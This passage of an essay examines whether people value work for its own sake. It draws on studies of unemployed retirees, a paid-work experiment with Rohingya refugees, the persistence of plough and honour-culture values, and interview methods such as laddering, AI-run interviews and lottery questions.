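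Jahoda's list may also be missing a sense of competence. Zechmann and Paul (2019), in *Why do individuals suffer during unemployment?*, questioned people six times during unemployment and after some had found new jobs. Those who found work felt more competent, and this affected their mental health. The warehouse worker's pride in being fast would fit better under competence than under any of Jahoda's five headings.

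### Becoming a pensioner without changing anything else

When an unemployed person retires, little changes except their status. They still have no job, and their pension is often close to what they were already living on. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used a yearly German survey to track how such people's life satisfaction changes.

In their 2011 working paper, Hetschko and colleagues followed 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before they retired, and about 2,100 who had worked until they retired. On a scale from 0 to 10, the unemployed group's average satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when they retired, while the other group's stayed at 7.2. The unemployed group's incomes rose by about 6%, but their satisfaction still increased after the researchers adjusted for income, health and whether they had been looking for work.

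Their explanation is a social norm. Germans expect people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. An unemployed man who retires at New Year breaks the norm in December and complies with it in January, though he spends both months the same way.

This lets us separate valuing work from valuing compliance with a norm to work. Suppose the warehouse worker's satisfaction falls by one point when she loses her job. She loses *x* of that point because she misses the work, and 1 − *x* because people her age are expected to have a job. When she becomes a pensioner, she regains 1 − *x* because nobody expects her to work anymore, but she still misses the work as much as before. If her satisfaction recovers completely, *x* was zero, and the whole drop came from violating the norm.

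When the Germans retired, their satisfaction returned, on average, to its level before their last spell of unemployment, according to VoxEU's *how retiring makes unemployed happier*. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that losing daily structure and social contact does not matter much in the long run, because retirement restores neither.

That conclusion is too strong. Retirement also ends the job centre's demands and the worry about ever finding work again. A man who loved his trade might also feel better once he stops hoping to return to it. He would have given up a terminal value because it was out of reach, and his satisfaction would rise just as if he had only cared about the norm. Hetschko and colleagues themselves suggest that hope keeps the unemployed unhappy. They also excluded people who still planned to go back to work, though that was only 48 of 744 people.

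Two further results support the norm as the explanation. The gain was larger for men, who probably face more pressure to have a job. Hetschko and colleagues also found a larger gain among people who had no say in when they retired, so the gain does not depend on people retiring when they felt ready.

Even then, such a man may want to do what people expect of him, or he may think that everyone who can work should, and that at 65 he has done his share. Either motive fits his relief at retiring. If AI made work unnecessary and nobody expected it any more, a man with the first motive could stop at 40 with a clear conscience, but a man with the second might not.

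### Paying to work in a refugee camp

The German study shows how people without work feel when the norm stops applying to them. An experiment in Bangladesh did the reverse, giving work to people who had none and separating its effects from those of the pay. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, recruited 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, whom Bangladeshi law bars from formal employment. For eight weeks, chance decided which of three groups each block of the camp belonged to:

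- The work group earned 150 taka (about $1.80) a day for an average of three days a week. Four times a day, they recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all.
- The cash group received 450 taka a week, as much as the workers earned, for answering a five-minute survey.
- The control group received 50 taka a week for the same survey.

Work raised an index of wellbeing, which included depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, by 0.21. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear could not have improved their scores.

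Hussam and colleagues then offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept, using a procedure that gave them a reason to answer honestly. About 70% would work for nothing. The researchers offered these workers 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings, to answer a short survey instead. About 55% of all the workers turned down the money to work unpaid. The published abstract gives a figure of 66%. Nearly everyone who took the extra week finished the work.

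The people who chose unpaid work evidently did not do it for the wage, and unlike a lottery winner, they needed the money they gave up.

It is harder to say what the workers wanted instead. The researchers gave some of them a calendar of their shifts, but it made no difference to their wellbeing. Workers spent the rest of their day much as the cash group did, and their few extra conversations took place on days off. The clearest change was that workers rated themselves as more valuable to their families. Among men, the job raised this rating, while cash alone seemed to lower it.

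A wish to be providers would not by itself explain the men's choice, because a man who turns down 200 taka to work for nothing brings home less than he could have. Either his family would have to respect him for having a job, whatever it paid, or he would have to want something else from it. The workers' wellbeing also fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since their last shift, which suggests that doing the work mattered as well as having a job.

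The refugees had little else to do. They spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure, much of it napping or sitting idle. The researchers also recruited only people who were willing to work, and the job was light and lasted two months. So the experiment shows that many people prefer useful work to enforced idleness, even when they have to give up money for it. Someone with hobbies, a social life and money to travel might not make the same choice.

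### Selection, ageing and real change

Suppose a survey finds that retired people care less about achievement than people with jobs do. Leaving work may have changed their values, but the people who cared least about achievement may also have retired first (selection), or people may care less about it as they age, whether or not they work. Following the same people over time deals with selection, and comparing them with people of the same age who are still working helps to deal with ageing.

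Selection can account for much of what looks like lasting harm from unemployment. In the German survey, people who retired from unemployment remained about 0.7 points less satisfied than people who retired from a job, but Hetschko and colleagues found that most of this gap existed before the unemployment began. Among those who retired from unemployment but still had a job three years before retiring, satisfaction at that time was already 6.3, compared with 7.3 for people who went on working until retirement.

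Ageing complicates the studies of food, because a man of 70 may need fewer calories than a man of 58. Stephens and Toohey therefore also used records that followed the same men for about six years, and compared changes in those who retired with changes in those who did not. They still found that men ate less when they retired, but the estimate was less certain.

Chan and colleagues report that retirement is associated, on average, with a small drop in people's sense of purpose and meaning. However, people who leave physically demanding jobs with little freedom often gain a sense of purpose. Their jobs may have taken the time and energy they needed for things they cared about more.

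A purpose score shows whether a person has a purpose, but not what it is. A nurse might score 8 out of 10 because of her patients and, after retiring, score 8 again because of her grandchildren. She may have valued being needed all along, or she may have stopped caring about nursing and started caring about something new. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people what matters to them before and after they retire, and also ask people their age who keep working.

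### What makes it easier to stop

Chan and colleagues compared unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. They conclude that three things largely determine how well people live without a job.

The first is whether they chose to stop. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that someone or something forced them out, and they report worse health and wellbeing than those who chose to go, even when researchers allow for differences in health and income. A study of mothers found the same pattern. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job coped worst, worse even than those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home. An average effect of "not working" therefore combines people who want different things. (Unhappy people may also be more likely to say afterwards that they had no choice.)

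It also matters whether people can get what work gave them elsewhere. Older people who volunteer tend to be more satisfied and have more sense of purpose, though healthy and cheerful people are probably more likely to volunteer. Some studies find these benefits at just one hour a week, far less than Jahoda would have expected anyone to need. Chan and colleagues also doubt that social contact is a separate benefit of having a job. Unemployed Europeans see friends and family about as often as other people do, and when they drop out of clubs and outings, the main reason seems to be a lack of money.

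The third influence is what other people do and expect. Losing a job hurts more in countries with a stronger norm to work. In Britain, it hurts less when a person's partner, household or region is also out of work. Chan and colleagues infer that the norm could weaken if AI displaced almost everyone, but would probably survive if it displaced only some people, who would then feel its full effect. People who still have jobs can also feel worse when others lose theirs, perhaps because they fear losing their own.

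### Which parts of work look like ends

A latent function is something a job supplies, whether or not the worker values it. Chan and colleagues cite good evidence that retiring speeds up the decline of memory and other mental abilities. Work may therefore protect a clerk's memory, but if she has never thought about that benefit, it is neither a means nor an end for her. We need evidence of what people want as well as of what is good for them.

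How much people enjoy work also does not show whether they value it as an end. Chan and colleagues describe research in which unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but felt about as good over the course of a day because they spent more of it at leisure. If such people value work as an end, they care about having it in their lives more than they enjoy it from hour to hour.

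The table sorts the parts of the job according to how easily something else seems able to replace them.

| What work supplies | What else could supply it | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A pension, a prize or free goods | A means |
| Time structure and activity | Volunteering or a hobby | Mostly a means, since many retired people are content with less activity |
| Company | Friends, family and clubs | Company may be an end, but the workplace is one source among several |
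| Compliance with the norm to work | Reaching pension age, or a change in the norm | An end for some people and a means to respect for others, and in neither case a reason to work once the norm has gone |
| Being useful and having others value you | Perhaps volunteering or caring for someone | The likeliest terminal value, though people may want it partly for the respect |
| The work itself | Nothing, if it is an end | Undecided |

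Being useful comes closest to a terminal value because people gave up money for a job that let them be useful, and because collective purpose predicts mental health better than the other latent functions do. The main evidence against this is that the German pensioners became more satisfied without, as far as we know, becoming more useful. Usefulness may matter most to people who think they ought to be useful.

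The refugee experiment could have done more to settle the last two rows by adding a group of workers who did the same tallying but knew that nobody would read their sheets. If they also turned down 200 taka so that they could keep working, they would seem to want the activity, the routine or the title of a job. If they took the money while the others kept working without pay, usefulness would be the better explanation.

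## Values that outlast the conditions that produced them in whole societies

No whole society has yet lost the need to work, but many have lost narrower needs, such as steering a plough or guarding a herd. Researchers have looked for what remains of the values those needs seem to have created.

### The plough and women's work

The economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970 that some beliefs about women arose from the farm tools people used. Controlling a plough and the animal that pulls it takes more upper-body strength than using a hoe, and is hard to do while minding children. So in plough societies, men worked in the fields and women worked at home, and Boserup thought people came to see this arrangement as natural.

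Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested Ester Boserup's idea that differences in gender roles originated partly in whether societies farmed with the plough. They matched the world's languages to records of 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation, then estimated what share of each country's people had ancestors who used the plough. In 2000, the share of women in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where nobody's had, after adjusting for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies. The average share was 51%. Plough ancestry accounted for only about 6% of the variation between countries.

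Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To check, Alesina and colleagues relied on the fact that wheat, barley and rye repay ploughing more than sorghum and millet do. People whose ancestors lived on land suited to wheat, barley and rye were more likely to have plough-using ancestors, and they have less equal gender roles today. But land suited to sorghum and millet went with much higher female employment, even though it made little difference to whether people ploughed. Crops, or the climates they grow in, may therefore affect women's work in ways that don't involve the plough.

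Most research of this kind is open to a more general criticism, which is that neighbouring countries resemble each other in many ways and so are not independent pieces of evidence. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly showed that random numbers can seem to explain modern outcomes very well if nearby places get similar numbers.

The children of immigrants are a better test of whether the belief itself survived, because they face the same laws and employers but have parents from different places. Among American women with foreign-born parents, Alesina and colleagues found that plough ancestry lowered the share in the labour force by 4 to 6 percentage points. In Europe, the same ancestry made immigrants' children 7 to 9 points more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. Both effects are a third to a half the size of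 the corresponding effects across countries, which suggests that families pass on part of the difference and that laws, markets and other surroundings produce the rest.

This part may be smaller than it looks. The European effect is half as large without an adjustment for the income of the parents' country, and immigrants who live near each other may recreate the pressures of their home country. American women were also less likely to work if their husband's parents came from a plough country, so some may have stayed at home because of what their husbands wanted.

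The study also measures differences between groups, which can last even as every group changes. In the United States, the share of women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% in 1950 to 46% in 1970. Knowing that plough ancestry still mattered would not have been enough to predict this rise, since people's ancestry does not change.

### Herders and insults

Herds are easy to steal, so where no sheriff is near, a herder is safer if people believe he will retaliate against anyone who crosses him. In *Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen (1996) argued that herders from the fringes of Britain brought this readiness to retaliate to the American South, and that it still leads to violence there. White men in the South kill more often than white men in the North during arguments and other conflicts, but not during robberies or burglaries.

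In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues studied the question in a laboratory. They recruited white male students at the University of Michigan, some of whom had grown up in the South. A man working for the experimenters bumped into some of the students in a corridor and swore at them.

In the first experiment, with 83 students, the men then finished a story in which someone makes a pass at another man's fiancée. Of the insulted southerners, 75% gave it a violent or threatening ending, compared with 20% of the other southerners. The insult had no clear effect on northerners. In the second, with 173 students, the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in insulted southerners and by 33% to 42% in the other groups. In the third, with 148 students, a very large man strode towards them down the middle of the narrow corridor. Southerners normally stepped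 aside at about nine feet, but after an insult they waited until he was about three feet away.

The southern students had never needed to protect a herd. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the norm has become "functionally autonomous", in Allport's phrase, and that other people now enforce it. Southerners insulted in front of a witness thought he saw them as less manly, but did not rate themselves as less manly. This suggests that they wanted to protect their reputation, which would make fighting back a means to that end. However, southerners reacted about as strongly when nobody had seen the insult. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the witnesses being strangers, but it could also mean that the men cared about answering an insult whether or not anyone was watching.

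The experiments have other limits. Several measures showed no effect, including how students completed ambiguous words and how large an electric shock they agreed to take. The southerners were well-off young men who had chosen to study in the North, and nobody checked whether their ancestors had kept animals.

Other researchers had trouble finding a reliable link between Southern homicide and herding or particular settlers. Grosjean (2014), in *A History of Violence*, found one by also considering how strong local institutions were. She used the 1790 census to find where the Scots-Irish (people from Scotland and Protestant Ulster) had settled, and compared this with homicide between 2000 and 2007 in 147 counties. She found no clear relationship across all the counties, but in the Deep South each extra percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers was associated with 17% more homicides overall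 and 25% more homicides by white offenders.

The second figure amounts to about half a killing per 100,000 white residents a year, and the Deep South in this sample is only 39 counties in Virginia and the Carolinas. But the pattern fits the theory in that Scots-Irish settlement predicted homicide only where formal institutions had been weak, which Grosjean judged by how recently the county was founded and how few newspapers it had. Weak institutions without Scots-Irish settlers did not predict it. She cautions that something else about these counties could explain the result, since she had no natural experiment that varied their institutions.

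If Grosjean is right, this is not a clear case of a value that outlived its purpose, because people who could not rely on a court still had a use for a fearsome reputation after herding declined. The value weakened as Southern institutions improved. The link between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide has been shrinking since the early 1980s. Southerners of Scots-Irish descent are more likely to own a gun and less likely to trust the federal government, but mainly if they were born before 1953.

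### Evidence that values follow conditions

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart expected this kind of fading. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977) and later work, he explained changes in values with two hypotheses. According to the scarcity hypothesis, people prioritise whatever is in short supply. According to the socialisation hypothesis, their basic priorities mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in, so the values of a society that grows richer change mainly as new generations replace old ones.

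The two together predict a long delay. Suppose adults live from 20 to 80, their values are fixed by 20, and every age group is the same size. If scarcity ended for everyone today, the first people to grow up entirely without it would reach adulthood in 20 years. People who had grown up without scarcity would make up half of all adults after 50 years and all of them after 80. The society's average values would keep changing for decades without any adult's values changing.

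In his surveys, Inglehart asked people to choose their top two from four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two materialists and those who chose the last two postmaterialists. In six western European countries around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, but the two groups were about the same size among the youngest. The younger generations did not become steadily more materialist as they aged over the following decades, which counts against old age as the explanation for the gap.

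The political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt objected in 1991 that the survey questions used to measure postmaterialism are too sensitive to current events. When inflation falls and unemployment rises, fewer people choose "fighting rising prices", and since no option mentions jobs, some people who are worried about money get counted as postmaterialists. Younger people also tend to have more education, which could explain part of the difference between generations.

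Rankings are also hard to use for predicting terminal values because they show what people want more of at the moment. Someone who has always had enough to eat may rank free speech above food prices and still care about food as much as anyone, as she would discover in a famine. So a value may fall in the ranking only because people have enough of it.

The historian Ian Morris argued in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that how a society captures energy determines how large and organised it can be, and that competition between societies favours the values that suit that size and organisation. In his account, foragers own little and move often, so they mostly value equality. Farming societies needed people to accept landlords, kings and male authority. Societies that burn fossil fuels do better with educated and mobile workers, and their people came to reject inherited rank and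 violence.

Classical Athens fits Morris's theory poorly, since its economy rested on farming but its male citizens governed themselves as equals. It is also easy to decide after the fact that a society needed whatever values it had, so a stronger version of the theory would predict which values a new source of energy will favour and how soon. Values that suit the rulers of a farming society may not suit the people who work its fields, so Morris's critics can also ask whose needs count.

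In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies. They found that economic development tended to move values in the same direction everywhere, but the values of historically Protestant, Catholic and Confucian societies remained distinct even as they changed.

### Where traditions last longest

Some societies hold on to old values more than others. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) offers an explanation. If the climate hardly changes from one generation to the next, the customs that worked for your grandparents will probably work for you, so it makes sense to copy them. Copying them is riskier when the climate keeps changing.

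In "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change," Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn measured how much the climate had varied across 20-year generations from 500 to 1900 in the places where people's ancestors lived. People whose ancestors had more stable climates said tradition mattered more to them. Their societies also changed less over time in women's employment, polygamy and marriage between cousins. The pattern also held among people who had moved or come under pressure to assimilate. Children of immigrants to the United States were more likely to marry within their group and speak its language at home if their ancestors came from stable climates, and Indigenous peoples of North America from stable climates were more likely to have kept their languages.

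This is also a correlation across places, so Kelly's warning applies to it. If it holds, it suggests people will differ in how long they keep up work or thrift after the need for them ends, even if they started with the same need. On this theory, tradition starts out as a means, because copying one's grandparents is an easy way to find out what works. A sudden end to scarcity would make the grandparents poor guides. But the theory describes adjustment over many generations and doesn't show how fast people would notice the change.

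### People who never had to work

Clara Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026) looks at how people spent their time in societies where jobs brought neither status nor meaning. Nobles at the court of Louis XIV had every comfort and some of the best plays in Europe, but they went to the theatre to see who else was there. The duke of Saint-Simon's memoirs are mostly about intrigue and rank, including a long dispute over who could wear a certain hat in front of dukes.

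Collier's more recent example is Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in an American city. Only one had a job. They spent much of their time on the boards of charities, operas and hospitals, mostly raising money. Most enjoyed the work, but about a third disliked it and did it because people like them were supposed to. They seemed to care little whether it achieved anything, and one told Ostrander that the "illusion of being useful" satisfied her.

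That remark complicates the case that usefulness is a terminal value. These women wanted to feel useful, or to have others see them as useful, and did not seem to mind much whether they actually were. The Rohingya refugees who worked without pay might have wanted the same.

Collier also discusses working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston, who had jobs but thought little about them and cared most about long evenings with relatives and old friends. She argues that people in all three groups got their dignity from belonging, so they worked hard to keep outsiders out and members in line.

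None of these groups can stand for a whole population without work. Courtiers were a tiny minority, born into centuries-old ranks, who competed for favours that only a king could grant. They had servants, and they were partly defending their position above people who had to work. If nobody had to work, freedom from it would no longer set anyone apart. Ostrander's women had husbands who earned or managed money, and the Bostonians needed their wages. We also know the court mainly through people who liked to write about it. Collier herself doubts that a world without work would inevitably lead to the life of Versailles.

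The cases show that people can live without work for generations and not miss it, as long as they have another way to earn respect. Collier adds that before industrialisation few people thought of work as dignified in itself, although most people had to do it. Evidently, people don't come to prize work just because they have long needed to do it.

### Why survival does not prove that a value is terminal

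When a value survives the need that created it, people may have come to hold it for its own sake, but at least four other explanations are possible.

Institutions can sustain a value. A country that once kept women at home may still have tax rules and school hours that make it costly for them to work. Employers and newspapers can also sustain a culture of honour. In Nisbett and Cohen's *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, companies across the United States received letters from invented job applicants who said they had killed a man in a conflict over honour. Companies in the South and West replied with more understanding than those in the North.

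People may also keep up a practice because everyone else does. Suppose food is free and nobody in a town likes warehouse work. This dislike contributes −3 to each person's log-odds of going in, but neighbours respect people who work, which adds 6 times the share of the town that works. If 93% work, the log-odds are about 5.6 − 3 = 2.6, so 93% keep working. If 7% work, the log-odds are about 0.4 − 3 = −2.6, so 7% keep working. People have the same reward function in both cases, including a dislike of the work and a wish for respect. In the first case, the work ethic could last for centuries, then collapse if attendance ever fell below half.

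*Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, reports that most of the young married men surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%.

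A third explanation is that people learn slowly. Alesina and colleagues describe cultural beliefs as rules of thumb, which save people from working out what is best each time. Someone who follows an outdated rule still wants what the rule was supposed to get her, and would drop the rule if she learned that it no longer worked.

Finally, a value can gain a new function. A family that no longer needs to save for bad harvests may use its thrift to pay for university. A reputation for toughness, which helps herders deter thieves, can be just as useful in a town without a court.

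| Why the value survives | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|
| Institutions reward it | It weakens in people who move to a place with different institutions, or when the laws change |
| Everyone expects it of everyone else | It weakens when people learn that others privately disagree, or when nobody can see what they do |
| People have not yet learned that conditions changed | It weakens with information and experience, and sooner where the change is easy to notice |
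| It serves a new need | It weakens when something else meets the new need |
| People hold it for its own sake | It continues through all of these changes, even at some cost, and substitutes do not satisfy |

The children of immigrants provide only the first test, because their parents, husbands and neighbours may still expect the old behaviour. Grosjean's comparison of counties comes closer to providing the fourth. None of these studies applies all the tests to the same people, so none shows that a value that outlived its original function had become terminal.

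The tests also have to allow for time, because years in a new place can change a person's terminal values. Parents may also teach their children that a rule of thumb is good in itself. A man who saves string because his grandmother did could then value saving it for its own sake, even though she did it only because it was useful.

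## Asking people what they value for its own sake

We could ask the man who saves string why he does it. He might say that string comes in handy, that he can't stand waste, or that it reminds him of his grandmother, and each answer suggests something different about what he would do if string were free. Asking is easy, and we can ask about conditions that nobody has lived in. But he may not know why he saves string, or he may prefer to give a better-sounding reason.

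### Laddering

Market researchers use a method called laddering to find out what lies behind a preference. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* traces it to a 1965 dissertation by the psychologist Dennis Hinkle, who thought that people's more abstract ideas resist change more than their concrete ones. In 1982, Jonathan Gutman proposed a theory of shopping that suited the method: people choose a product's attributes for their consequences, and want those consequences because of their values. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, describe the interview, which takes about an hour:

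1. Ask for a distinction. For example, show the person three drinks and ask how two of them are alike and different from the third.
2. Ask which side of the distinction they prefer.
3. Ask why that is important to them, then why that answer is important, and so on.
4. Stop when the answers no longer lead anywhere higher.
5. Sort the answers into attributes, consequences and values.

Suppose an interviewer asks the warehouse worker why she prefers the early shift, then keeps asking why each answer matters to her. She says the early team is fast, so they finish loading before the drivers arrive and no driver has to wait on her account. That matters to her because she likes people to be able to rely on her. When the interviewer asks why once more, she says that she just does. If she values being relied on for its own sake, she might be as happy keeping a football club's accounts.

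The interviewer has to judge when to stop asking why. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes a version in which the ladder reaches a value when the interviewer notices that the why-questions have come to an end.

In one of Reynolds and Gutman's sample interviews, a man says he likes a full-bodied wine cooler after work because he just enjoys it. Reynolds and Gutman treat this answer, which sounds like a terminal value, as a block to get past. The interviewer asks what he would drink instead. He says beer, but then he would keep drinking, fall asleep early and miss the chance to talk to his wife. The finished ladder runs from the taste of the drink to a good family life. He may well care about both, but the method treats a pleasure that serves no further purpose as an unfinished ladder.

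### Where the answers go wrong

People sometimes invent reasons. In another sample interview, a respondent sees no benefit in a drink's bubbles. The interviewer stays silent, and the respondent then says they are refreshing, which makes the drink a reward for finishing a chore. He may have remembered this or made it up to fill the silence.

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a clear case of people inventing reasons for their choices. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them.

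Answers can also be circular. A man might say he works to keep fit and keeps fit so that he can work. He may have no further reason, or he may be avoiding the question, which Reynolds and Gutman say often happens as the questions become personal.

Other people stop at an answer that sounds respectable. When someone says he works for his family, the questions usually end there, whether or not he would come home earlier if he could afford to.

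Interviewers can stop too soon as well. In *LadderTeam*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) had language models question scripted respondents about problems with software. The models properly finished 99.1% of 216 interviews but reached the answer at the end of the script in only 81%. They often accepted a brief, intermediate answer as the last one. These ladders led to design requirements rather than values, but an interviewer who stops early when asking about work would similarly record a means as an end.

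Combining many interviews can also produce a chain of reasons that no single person has in mind. Reynolds and Gutman build a map from the links that enough people mention. If some people connect fast work with finishing early, and others connect finishing early with time for their children, the map may show a chain from fast work to time with children even if nobody made both links. This may not matter to an advertiser, but someone predicting what one worker will do needs that worker's own chain.

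In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), the psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank the values in two lists of 18, rather than asking them why they valued things. His terminal values were end-states such as freedom, true friendship and social recognition, and his instrumental values were ways of behaving such as being honest, helpful or ambitious. The rankings are quick to collect and easy to compare, but Rokeach decided in advance which values were terminal, which is what an interviewer would want to find out. Someone who values honesty for its own sake still has to rank it as instrumental, and social recognition counts as terminal even for someone who wants it only because it leads to promotion. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values largely replaced Rokeach's in the 1990s, dropped the division between terminal and instrumental values.

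### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to collect values for training AI systems without relying on a fixed list or on slogans. They define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding any that are "merely instrumental". For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open, and also wants it to be quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

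The interviewer was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. It asked people how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. It then had instructions to check that the person's criteria weren't only means to something else, and it wrote them on a "values card" for the person to correct.

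In a second stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants judged whether the character had become wiser. When most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting network is called the moral graph.

In a trial with 500 Americans, 97% arrived at a values card, and the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt the process represented them well. After seeing one value that others had voted wiser than their own and one that others had voted less wise, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. The cards also seemed to apply beyond the question that prompted them, since participants endorsed cards written for a different question as often as cards written for their own, about 38% of the times they saw them.

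These results show that people recognised and accepted the cards, but not that the cards contain terminal values. In a transcript from Klingefjord and colleagues, a participant calls abortion murder and then describes a time when she thought she was pregnant. The chatbot asks whether consulting the Bible makes her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she says yes. Her card is called "Religious Adherence", and one of its four criteria is the consequences of not adhering. The chatbot never asks whether she would keep her faith if it gave her no guidance or confidence, so we can't tell whether she values her faith for its own sake.

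The stories can also present ends as means. In one, a parent moves from instilling discipline to encouraging curiosity after realising that both were really about a sense of achievement, and that curiosity produces more of it. This is progress if the parent valued discipline as a means to achievement, but a parent who values self-discipline for its own sake has only been offered a substitute.

### Interviews by the thousand

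Language models have made long interviews cheap. For *What 81,000 people*, published in March 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude to interview people about what they want from AI, with a set list of questions and follow-ups adapted to their answers.

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) used AI interviews to ask 466 Americans what gives their lives meaning. People wrote 142% more words than in ordinary text boxes, and sociologists rated the interviews as comparable to those of an average human expert working by text chat. Respondents mentioned caring for pets about as often as religion, though pets appear on neither of Rokeach's lists. In separate interviews with 422 French voters before an election, some preferred the AI because they felt it did not judge them, which might make people less tempted to give respectable answers.

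An interview can change the values it is supposed to record. In an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Although the models were instructed not to promote any value or recommend a choice, people's priorities shifted for a while towards personal interests and away from social ones. A worker might therefore rate her colleagues as less important after an interview about them than before it. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that the medium matters too, because people answered in a different style when they spoke than when they typed.

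### The lottery question

Another approach is to ask people whether they would keep doing something if they no longer needed to. In a 1955 study, the sociologists Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss asked 401 employed American men whether they would go on working if they inherited enough money to live comfortably. Eighty percent said they would, most often to keep themselves occupied.

Later surveys usually replaced the inheritance with a lottery win. Lyons's *$10 Million Question* reports a Gallup poll from August 2004 in which 55% of 580 American workers said they would keep working after winning $10 million and 44% said they would stop. Morse and Weiss asked only men and described a smaller fortune, so the difference between the two results doesn't show that Americans became less enthusiastic about work. Among men in the Gallup poll, 61% said they would keep working.

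The answers also depend on whether the question is about work in general or the person's present job. Of the people in the Gallup poll who would carry on working, 35% would look for a different job, so only about 36% of all the workers would stay where they were. Of the workers who were completely satisfied with their jobs, 66% would keep working, compared with 44% of the rest.

The source of the money seems to matter less. Pelc, in *On Paying Workers to Stop Working*, asked 3,145 Americans in 2023 how likely they would be to leave their job if a lottery prize replaced their income for life, and if a government programme did so on condition that they quit. On a scale from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.58 for the lottery and 6.34 for the programme. Someone interested only in money should be readier to quit under the programme, because a lottery winner who stays gets a wage on top of the prize.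 The small difference in the other direction suggests that some people dislike taking money from the government for not working. (Only about half of the respondents had a job, so many were imagining the work as well as the money.)

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) asked a more precise version of this question in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs first sorted workers by their main motive. A third were intrinsically motivated, meaning that they valued the job for its purpose, learning or contribution to society. Another 26% were transactional, working mainly for pay and benefits, while 23% worked mainly for the community and 17% mainly for status. The shares were similar across occupations and income levels.

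Jacobs then asked what percentage of their salary people would need as a guaranteed income to quit their jobs. Most would quit for their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120%. The median intrinsic worker wanted 80% and the median transactional worker 70%.

This 10-point gap makes the groups look more different than they are. The offers moved in steps of 10 points, so the medians would be a whole step apart even if 51% of one group and 49% of the other accepted 70% or less. After adjusting for income, occupation, country and other differences, Jacobs found an average gap of about 2 points, or 5 to 6 when he took account of people who refused every offer. Nearly a quarter of intrinsic workers refused every offer, compared with an implied 18% or so of the other workers. Knowing someone's main motive therefore helps only a little in predicting whether she would stay.

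Both medians are also below 100%, so even the typical intrinsic worker would give up a fifth of her income to leave. She may still value her work for its own sake but want something else more, such as time with her children, or she may expect to find what she values outside her job. People attached to their jobs for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something like work if they had the income but could no longer do their job.

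### Attachment to the life one has

Someone who says she would stay in her job might value the work, or might just prefer what she is used to. Philosophers ran into this problem with a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your brain. You would believe the experiences were real. If you would refuse to plug in for life, he argued, you care about something besides how your life feels from the inside. The machine could make the warehouse worker feel useful even if nobody needed her.

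In later surveys, most people did refuse to plug in. But plugging in also means leaving the only life they know, so the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had always been in the machine and could now leave. When he gave no details of their real life outside, 46% chose to stay. The share was 50% when they were told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 87% when they were told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison.

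If people refused Nozick's experience machine only because they valued reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to unplug when they knew of nothing bad about life outside it. De Brigard concluded that many people's answers reflect a preference for the status quo. His students may also have been attached to particular people they would leave behind, and such attachment is not necessarily a mistake.

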